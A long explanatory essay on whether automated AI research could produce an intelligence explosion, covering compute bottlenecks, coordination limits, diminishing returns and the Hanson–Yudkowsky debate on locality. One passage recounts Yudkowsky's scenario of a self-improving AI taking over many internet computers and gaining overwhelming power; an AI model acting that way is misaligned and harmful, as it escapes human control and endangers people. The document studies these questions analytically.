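With *s* at 0.5, *λ* at 0.8 and equal weights, the totals are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5, so only substitutes would allow an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think an *s* above 1 is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

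The study uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the study measures how much the labs' ratio of compute to staff changed in response.

In the first specification, the inputs are staff and research compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the second, the inputs are staff and near-frontier experiments (experiments whose size keeps pace with the largest models), and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

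The same data can support opposite conclusions about whether labs can easily replace compute, because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose a lab's largest model takes 1,000 units of compute and a useful experiment takes 1% of that. At $1 a unit, the experiment costs $10. If the next model takes ten times as much compute and the price falls to 50 cents a unit, the experiment costs $50. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which is what firms do when they can easily substitute one input for another. But if labs needed near-frontier experiments, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as firms do when they can't easily replace it.

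Whitfill and Wu don't say which specification is right. They had better data for the first. But if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of the training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

Whitfill and Wu also acknowledge that their staff numbers do not separate researchers from other employees, and that they had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They call their figures for research compute the coarsest. The Information, a news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on research compute as on training compute that year, perhaps because the two sources separate research from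 training differently.

The true ratio of research compute to training compute may vary, which matters because the regression depends on changes. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong value would do little harm. For Olmo, development went from using about as much compute as the final runs to 4.6 times as much between two sets of models. Assuming a constant ratio is a particular problem for the second specification. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and the estimate depends on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

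The first estimate, 2.58, is not firm because it depends on how the price of compute is calculated. A different calculation lowered the elasticity to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. With equal weights, that would cap the speed at about 325 times today's, which is too high to matter early on. Every version of the second specification gave an elasticity near or below zero.

Chen and colleagues call the split between the two results the empirical crux of the debate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The answer affects who can take part, because if progress needs near-frontier experiments, the feedback can be fast only in labs with enough chips to run them.

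### The case that the bottleneck is weak

Davidson thinks compute will probably not hold back a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. He distrusts the estimates from other industries, partly because the ratio of labour to capital in those studies typically changes by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. Elasticities estimated over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

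The formula also counts workers but ignores how good they are. Davidson cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab became as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, better staff alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

His strongest argument is based on researchers' need to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. AI labour doubles for the same reason. When both inputs double, the formula gives twice the speed whatever the exponent is, so there is no ceiling.

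A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because they make the largest model more capable by the same amount. Davidson replies that labs might learn enough from experiments that are small compared with the largest models. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and so reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments.

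That history is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a lot in those years, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the past gains may therefore have depended on ever larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would end.

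Another objection to low ceilings applies the formula to the past. The formula treats the two inputs symmetrically, so it also limits the gains from compute alone. In 2012, when AI researchers had very few chips, an exponent of −0.4 would have implied that unlimited compute could never make progress more than 5.7 times as fast. Compute for AI experiments has since grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, far more than research labour, and researchers still want more. Labs have also spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, whereas such a low elasticity implies that the share should have shrunk.

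Davidson accepts this as a further reason to put the exponent above −0.2. But he defends the formula against the most extreme version of the objection, in which a modern lab has only an abacus. Equal weights describe a lab that is short of both researchers and computing power. A lab with only an abacus would gain almost nothing from another researcher, so equal weights would be the wrong starting point. Today's labs pay very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for chips, which suggests that the labs are short of both.

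The objection from history is also weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments. Davidson guesses that their number has fallen only a little in a decade, while effective research labour has grown about tenfold. With an exponent of −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour relative to experiments means that another 1% of labour speeds up progress by about 0.28%, down from 0.5%, which is a tighter bottleneck but still a plausible one.

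A stronger objection to this version is a thought experiment about a lab that has OpenAI's chips, but whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee and whose whole staff think ten times more slowly. This lab would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI does. So better and faster researchers help a great deal up to the present level, and it would be a strange coincidence if the gains stopped there. A defender of this version has to say that the slow lab would have no use for more chips, which Davidson finds hard to believe.

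He thinks the exponent is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says values in this range make little difference early on, but the table above suggests they make some. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if the exponent is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to be a constraint, but guessed that abundant AI labour might still make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, a range that covers most of the disagreement about the speed-up.

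Even without a ceiling, a fixed stock of chips slows progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, considered an elasticity of exactly 1. Their estimates of *r*, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles, had central values above 1 when they measured effort by published papers. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and stops growing, only a third of the feedback remains, and all the estimates fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. Dividing by three at that step instead would have lowered their final median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

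### Randomising the chips

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of old data would not settle the matter. Paper counts miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connection, a component of language models that came from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips at AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. For output, researchers mostly have only an average growth rate over several years.

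They proposed experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much algorithmic progress each makes. If people with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Another would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would separate the gains that come from better data from those that come from better algorithms. They admitted that this approach is seriously limited because checking an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford.

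Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give their teams random amounts of labour and compute. Labs could save money by using AI for the extra labour. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling an input, however, may be too small a change to reveal a ceiling. With equal weights, twice the labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast if the exponent is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if it is 0. No survey of managers could detect that difference. With 100 times the labour, progress is 3.9 times as fast if the exponent is −0.4 and 10 times as fast if it is 0. No lab could hire 100 times as many people for a trial, so AI labour could make such a test possible as well as save money.

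### Running a model and improving it

Chips also limit what a company can do with successful research. Burtsev models this limit separately from the feedback. In his model, a system of a given capability needs a certain amount of compute to run. If data centres can't supply it, nobody can deploy that capability, but the reproduction number at each level of capability stays the same.

He measures the slack as headroom, the compute available when software first reaches the AGI threshold divided by the compute that AGI needs. For illustration, he assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the compute supply grows by about 28% a year. He applies this to the scenario in which the reproduction number barely exceeds 1 and software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. With a headroom of 8, a lack of compute would never slow progress. With a headroom of 2, compute would run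 short after AGI, and getting from AGI to ASI would take nearly 16 years. With a headroom of 0.75, AGI would come about a year late and ASI almost eight years late.

The supply of chips has recently grown much faster than Burtsev assumes. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 3.3-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years, compared with 18 under Burtsev's assumption.

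Even that would be slow compared with a very fast take-off. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to ASI in about five months. The supply of compute would grow by only half in that time, so either about 66 times as much compute as AGI needs would have to be available at the start, or better algorithms would have to reduce the amount needed for ASI.

Running AI and improving it can be cleanly separated only for chips that no one needs for research. Burtsev notes that extra compute can also strengthen the feedback, for example by raising closure, the share of potential gains that survives development. Labs use experiments to decide which ideas survive, so if AI produced far more ideas than the chips could test, closure and the reproduction number would both fall. Whitfill and Wu's second specification describes that situation.

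Labs divide their chips between research and serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Moving all of it to research would roughly double the research compute, but this could be done only once, and the company would lose its income from those users.

So far, labs have been able to get more chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, its computing power rose about 17-fold. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic happened while the industry's stock of chips was growing quickly, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock.

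Power, money and local opposition could all slow this growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

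## Limits set by time, coordination and harder problems

More chips would not remove every limit on AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast progress could become once AI does all the research. They use values between 1.2 and 1.9 for *r*, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. At those values, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes no other bottleneck appears. But researchers often need one experiment's result before they can design the next, very large teams repeat each other's work, and the remaining improvements tend to be harder to find.

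### A million researchers on one problem

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of these researchers on its chips. Frontier labs now employ thousands.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that so many researchers could all be useful at once. A factory owner who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine it.

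No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably start again. Training a model also has to happen in sequence, because its calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but each experiment takes as long as before. A lab cannot avoid the sequence by trying every possible setting of the model's weights at once, because a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store or test.

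In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose 5% of a project has to happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest perfectly. The project then goes 1/(0.05 + 0.95/*N*) times as fast as with one worker. A hundred workers make it about 17 times as fast, and a million only about 20. The law holds for a fixed way of doing the work, but a better tool might shrink the 5%. An accurate simulator of the robot factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

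Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and put the results back together, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two numbers: the researchers a lab has, and the researchers its current tools can put to use. He thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could reverse that. There are three possible outcomes:

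- If the usable number grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, coordination causes no delay.
- If it grows more slowly than that but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

A small difference can determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Suppose *r* is 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, and each 1% improvement in software lets a lab run 1% more AI researchers. If the lab's tools can support only 0.9% more, the effective value of *r* is 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, and progress still accelerates. At 0.8%, the effective value is 0.96 and progress slows. If *r* is 1.9, any increase above about 0.53% is enough for progress to accelerate.

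Trammell also gives several reasons to expect AI researchers to coordinate better than people do. New agents can start with identical weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a lab can use. The agents can also become more intelligent, and they will presumably not leave to start a rival company. But copies of a model currently have the same biases, so a hundred of them may all miss the same idea. Trammell expects developers to make them more varied in time.

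Trammell shows that past data on *r* cannot establish that an explosion will follow, because those data come from much smaller workforces. His argument leaves open whether coordination will cause a delay, since hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem and amount of time, and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

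### Tasks that stay with people

People may still have to do some of the research after AI can do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the ceiling this puts on research capacity:

ceiling = *L* × (1 − *m*)^(−1/(1 − *z*))

Here *L* is human labour, *m* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *z* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. If *z* is 0, no task can substitute for another, so automating 90% of tasks raises capacity to at most 10 times today's level, and automating 99% raises it to at most 100 times. If *z* is 0.5, the limits are 100 and 10,000 times.

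A lab would run into a limit if it made its AI only more capable or only more efficient. More capable AI raises the ceiling by taking over more tasks, but it doesn't increase the number of AI workers. Efficiency gains let the lab run more workers on the same chips without raising the ceiling.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, and modeled growth becomes infinite within six years. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so it's unclear whether automation will advance fast enough.

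### Waiting for the next model

An improvement in AI also takes time to return as faster research. Burtsev calls this time the feedback delay and sets it at half a year in his main scenarios. He shows that as a lab's research throughput rises without limit, the rate at which a small lead in capability grows approaches

growth rate = ln(*R*) / delay

where *R* is the reproduction number. An improvement can contribute again only after it returns in a successor system, so a lead can multiply by at most *R* in each cycle. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the limit is ln(1.5)/0.5, or 0.81 a year. The lead grows 1.5-fold per cycle and 2.25-fold per year, which means it doubles in about ten months.

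With those values, Burtsev's equation gives the following results. Throughput is 1 at the start of his scenarios.

| Research throughput | Growth rate of a small lead (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 18 years |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 0.66 | 12.6 months |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| unlimited | 0.81 | 10.3 months |

The first hundredfold increase in throughput makes an enormous difference, and the next tenfold increase saves about two months. After that, only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number helps. With a three-month delay, the lead could double in about five months.

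Training runs cause much of the delay, since the longest take three months or more. Chan and colleagues write that developers can get around this by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient so that a given capability takes less of it. It is unclear how far either can go, but even partial success would matter. If a third of the feedback (0.5 out of 1.5) returned after one month through better scaffolding and extra training, while the rest still took six months, the lead would double in about seven months at very high throughput. The faster feedback could not sustain growth alone, because 0.5 is below 1.

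The limit follows strictly from Burtsev's equations, but it applies only to a small lead over the path that capability would otherwise have taken, and only while *R* stays constant. Total capability could still rise very fast if a lab keeps increasing its throughput. Burtsev also notes that other limits, including coordination, may take effect before a lab reaches this one.

### Apples out of reach

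Research also gets harder because people and AI use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but cannot reach the top of the tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, and a low apple is any improvement that the agent is able to find. In the simplest version of the model,

apples remaining = *h* × exp(−*H* − *G*) + (1 − *h*) × exp(−*H*)

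where *h* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and *H* and *G* are the amounts of human and agent searching. Both people and agents search the low apples, but only people search the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and $1 million buys either 0.1 units of human search or 1 unit of agent search. Agents get ahead quickly, but they leave at least 60% of the apples however much is spent on them. People working without agents overtake them at a budget of just over $5 million. METR (2026) proposes measuring how well agents do research by this crossing point, which it calls the expenditure horizon. METR has started to measure this horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

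The best plan in this example is to spend the first $1.8 million on agents, which pick a third of all the apples, and the rest on people. People then pick about 10% of the remaining apples for each further $1 million, the same share as without the agents, so the agents produce a jump in progress but no lasting increase in its rate. Running the same agents again adds very little, and the next jump comes with a stronger model.

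Results from the speedrun partly support this. Muon, a training method that people developed during the contest, cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. Two changes credited to AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent in March 2026 could find improvements worth between a week and a month of a professional's time. Newer agents can probably find larger improvements.

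We don't know how many easy improvements are left. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, write that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes and less from breakthroughs. This suggests that AI agents could contribute without making breakthroughs, though small changes are not always easy to find.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if the apples make the next robot taller. Without further human work, progress sustains itself only if the number of apples at the robot's current height, times the height each apple adds, is more than 1. Suppose picking 1% of the apples raises the next robot's reach by 0.8% of the tree's height. Where each 1% of the height holds 1.5% of the apples, the product is 1.2 and the robots keep growing. Where it holds only 0.9%, the product is 0.72 and they stall, even if there are plenty of apples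 higher up. People would then have to pick enough of the high apples to get the robots past the sparse stretch.

Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured the shape of the real tree. The model still exposes a weakness in forecasts that describe all of AI research with one number, such as algorithmic efficiency. Two algorithms can be equally efficient while one has many easy improvements left and the other has almost none.

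### One part of the system stays the same

A growth spurt, as described earlier, stalls when AI can improve only part of the system. If that part is one of two processes that cost the same, cutting its cost by 1% initially reduces the total cost by 0.5%. Once its cost has fallen tenfold, another 1% cut reduces the total by only 0.09%, and after a second tenfold fall, by only 0.01%. The feedback depends on total efficiency, so it weakens in the same proportion.

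Cunningham and colleagues show that this follows from arithmetic when costs are added together. Whether it would stop a real acceleration depends on how long AI remains unable to improve the other process. If AI learned to improve it, the acceleration could resume.

In Burtsev's scenarios, the whole current approach to AI has a capability limit, set at 1. Research gets harder as capability, *x*, approaches that limit. Its difficulty is 2/(1 − *x*), which rises from 2 today to 4 at the AGI threshold and 10 at the ASI threshold. In the temporary take-off scenario, where the feedback strength is 6, the reproduction number falls below 1 at a capability of about 0.67, between the two thresholds.

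If a new approach doubled the limit when the reproduction number had fallen to 1, the difficulty would drop from 6 to 1.5 and the reproduction number would jump to 4.

Burtsev proves that such a limit must end self-amplifying progress if the strength of the feedback stays bounded, but does not show where the limit is or how soon someone will raise it. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the friction would start to matter. AI could become vastly more capable before growth slows.

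### Losses along the way

In the Interconnects essay, Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but expects so much of the gain to be lost that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. A model that predicts text better is not always more useful. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks.

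The need for supervision also limits the gains from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. People will also still decide who gets chips and money, which will slow progress somewhat.

Burtsev's closure is the fraction of a potential gain that survives development. Suppose a gain passes through five steps on its way into the next model. If each step preserves 90% of it, 59% survives. If each preserves 80%, 33% survives. A reproduction number that would be 2 without losses falls to about 1.2 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. Progress sustains itself only if this number is above 1, so whether losses prevent that depends on how large they are.

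Lambert relies on experience of training models and does not measure the losses. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had almost doubled fits badly with a straight line, but it could still fit an S-shaped curve, which looks much like an exponential at first.

The need to check results slows research, and slows it more as the research gets harder. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a small language model, using one chip and training runs of about five minutes. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy considered them all real improvements. However, some of them were changes to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, and those gains probably would not carry over to another model.

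Suppose 3% of an agent's proposals are real improvements, as in that run, and a quick test passes 95% of the real ones and 5% of the useless ones. Then only 37% of the proposals that pass are real. If easy improvements run out and the share of real ones falls to 0.3%, only about 5% of those that pass are real. The lab then needs a slower, more accurate test, or many repeats.

### Learning from one's own output

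A model cannot get around this problem by trusting its own judgement. Chen and colleagues report that without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It did less for accuracy and moved the text towards what the revising model would have written. Self-correction works better when a model can check its answer against explicit rules. Most newer systems use an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

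Training on unchecked model output can also destroy knowledge, a failure called model collapse. Suppose a correct but unusual solution appears in one of every 1,000 outputs, and developers train the next model on 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the solution. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, a missing solution can never return, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten such rounds is about 84%. A larger sample slows the loss.

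Real training does not have to work this way. A proof checker or test suite that removes wrong answers adds information the model did not have. A model that solves a problem one time in ten can then learn from its correct attempts alone. The argument therefore rules out endless improvement only when the model trains on output without a reliable check.

The supply of outside signals differs between fields. AI research is in a better position than most, because agents can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. Progress in biology might depend on slower and more expensive physical experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the stock of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions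 with simulations and the real world, but progress would then again depend on how good the feedback is.

### How these limits differ with size

Coordination is a much smaller problem for a small group than for a large lab. Five people with 50 agents are unlikely to reach the ceiling that Trammell worries about, and they can agree quickly on how to use their chips. They can also get experimental results from a small model in minutes, while a lab may wait months for a frontier training run.

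But shorter cycles help them only a little. For example, a group and a lab might both have a reproduction number of 1.5, but throughputs of 1 and 100 on Burtsev's scale. Cutting the delay from six months to one month would then raise the growth rate of a small lead from 0.039 to 0.041 a year for the group, and from 0.66 to 2.1 a year for the lab. The group gains so little because it is limited mainly by how much research it can do.

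Agents can make up for some of that. In the apple-picking example, a group with $1 million picks 25% of the apples if it spends everything on agents and under 10% if it spends everything on people. A lab with $10 million picks 71% with the best mix of agents and people, and 63% with people alone. Agents multiply the group's result by about 2.7 and the lab's by only about 1.1. This advantage disappears if someone else has already used equally capable agents on the same problem.

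Small groups do best where checking a result takes few resources, as in making code faster. They are at a disadvantage when confirming a result takes a large training run, or when the only good evidence comes from millions of users. They also have more trouble finding harder improvements, because they have fewer experienced researchers. Unless they can train a better research agent themselves, their agents will find harder improvements only when someone else releases a stronger model.

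## One group or many

Small groups depend on what others release, and frontier labs do too, though less. The calculations so far mostly treated a developer as if it learned only from its own work. That assumption is more accurate when locality, the degree to which self-improvement happens inside one group, is high. A group's gains then mostly help that group improve further, and a small lead can grow. If locality is low, gains spread so quickly that all the groups improve together.

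This was a central dispute in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and towards the end Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history would match its impact. But Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

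### Yudkowsky's case for one project

Yudkowsky's argument has four premises.

1. Intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and good architecture comes from a few deep insights. One project could find them before anyone else does.
2. A well-designed mind needs little from outside. A few programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from data on the internet.
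3. AI systems with different designs cannot easily trade what they learn. Two systems that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it, so their later thoughts are in effect in different languages. Code has the same problem, because an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt the change for a system with another design.
4. Improvements to a self-improving system earn compound interest. If the improvements stay inside the system, so does the interest, and the system gets further and further ahead.

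Yudkowsky based the third premise on AI research as it was in 2008. Developers could sometimes get raw data from elsewhere, but they almost never imported anything that another program had already learned. He expected cheaper computing to make this even rarer, since a developer with plenty of computing power could take the data and repeat the learning.

He also thought a sudden gain in hardware could start the process. An AI that was improving itself slowly might rent or take over many computers on the internet. Every later improvement to its code would then run on all of them, which could be enough to make its improvement self-sustaining.

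### Hanson's case for many

Hanson divided an AI system into its architecture and its content, meaning its many small, modular features. He thought a system's abilities came mostly from its content. He and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this ten years earlier. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes Hanson's argument that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson considered that conclusion plainly false.

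Yudkowsky answered with a report on the work of Orr, a biologist who disputed the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations and found that the mutations behind adaptation fit an exponential distribution. That finding does not clearly favour either man. If the sizes of AI improvements also followed an exponential distribution, the largest fifth would account for about half of all progress.

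Hanson's next premise was that content accumulates in large communities. He imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed a similar cycle of improvement in 1962 but did not plan to dominate the world. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

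He then argued that these communities can share their work because technologies converge on standards. Inventors first try many incompatible designs. Later, most developers settle on a few, and those who stick with unusual ones tend to lose out. So the incompatible systems that Yudkowsky saw in 2008 could have been a sign that the field was young.

Hanson's last premise concerned trade and copying. He listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead tends to be larger if competitors have very unequal resources, if past wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, if competitors use the same standards, or if they need inputs from each other. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less extreme winners than earlier transitions, such as the origin of life.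 The whole AI sector might therefore grow very quickly without any one project getting vastly ahead.

The two men also disagreed about how large a lead would have to be. Hanson calculated that 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it about a million-fold. He considered this far too little, because an AI would need roughly the capacity of all humans together to take over the world. That is about ten billion times the capacity of one person, or about 33 doublings. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would need to improve only 100-fold to a million-fold past its critical point, or 7 to 20 doublings, to develop nanotechnology, which he expected to give it overwhelming power.

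Yudkowsky added that sharing among AI systems would not protect people. Biological humans cannot install improvements in their own minds, so an economy of AI systems could leave them behind even if no single system dominated.

Hanson later restated his view several times. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* describes a live debate between the two on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within weeks. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book that describes the scenario similarly, with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale.

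In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson applies the argument to insects, whose intelligence he thinks lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated environments. In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discuss a comparison with firms, which are already "superintelligences" in a sense and improve only slowly.

The arguments from 2011 and 2016 are about a team that starts with almost nothing. They are much weaker when applied to a company that already owns a noticeable share of the world's AI chips.

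### How the predictions have fared

So far, no small project has taken the lead. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises Yudkowsky for apparently believing that an organisation as small as MIRI, his research institute, could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* points out that compute mattered far more than Yudkowsky's models implied.

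A few people still defend the small-team scenario. *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* does so while acknowledging that most AI safety researchers consider the scenario either extraordinarily unlikely or already falsified. A small team would presumably need a design that uses much less compute than today's models. Nobody has shown that such a design is impossible, so the success of large labs doesn't rule the scenario out.

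Yudkowsky's premise about trade turned out to be half right. Developers still can't easily move a concept from inside one model into another with a different design. But they no longer need to, because language models take in and produce text. A lab can give its own model some of another model's skills by training it on that model's answers, even if the two networks have nothing in common internally.

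Hanson was right that developers would converge on similar designs and copy each other. Past improvements also mostly support him. The gains came largely from many small changes, and some of the bigger ideas, such as residual connections and Muon, came from outside the frontier labs' language work.

But Hanson was wrong about where the content would come from. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He preferred Cyc, a project that collected common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use. Today's models learned mainly from raw text. This still fits his view in one respect, since he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and internet text contains a lot of that.

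A few enormous companies do most of the frontier research and still learn from each other. Neither man described such an industry, but Hanson's list of factors fits it fairly well. The companies have far more money and chips than anyone else, which makes large leads more likely, while leaks and shared designs make them less likely. His comparison with slow-moving firms looks weaker now that METR has measured the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR's estimate was lower when it included models from all developers. This may be a small sign that some of the acceleration is local to Anthropic, but the two analyses use different data, and one year is too short to show a lasting gap.

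### The mathematics of shared improvement

Burtsev extends his model to several groups by replacing the single reproduction number with a matrix. Each entry describes how strongly a gain in group *j* helps group *i*:

*K*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *g*<sub>*ij*</sub> / *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *g*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how much a gain in group *j* raises the later research productivity of group *i*, and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the rate at which research gets harder for group *i*. The diagonal entries, where *i* = *j*, are the groups' own reproduction numbers. The other entries measure how much the groups learn from each other.

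The network reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. As a gain circulates among the groups, its total size eventually changes by this same factor in every cycle. If the number is above 1, the combined gains of the groups grow.

Suppose there are three equal groups, A, B and C. These numbers are assumed, not measured. Each group has an internal feedback of 0.6 and receives 0.25 from each of the other two. The network reproduction number is

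0.6 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1

No group could sustain its own improvement, since 0.6 is below 1, but the three together can. If group A makes a gain of size 1, it spreads like this:

| Cycle | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gain in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
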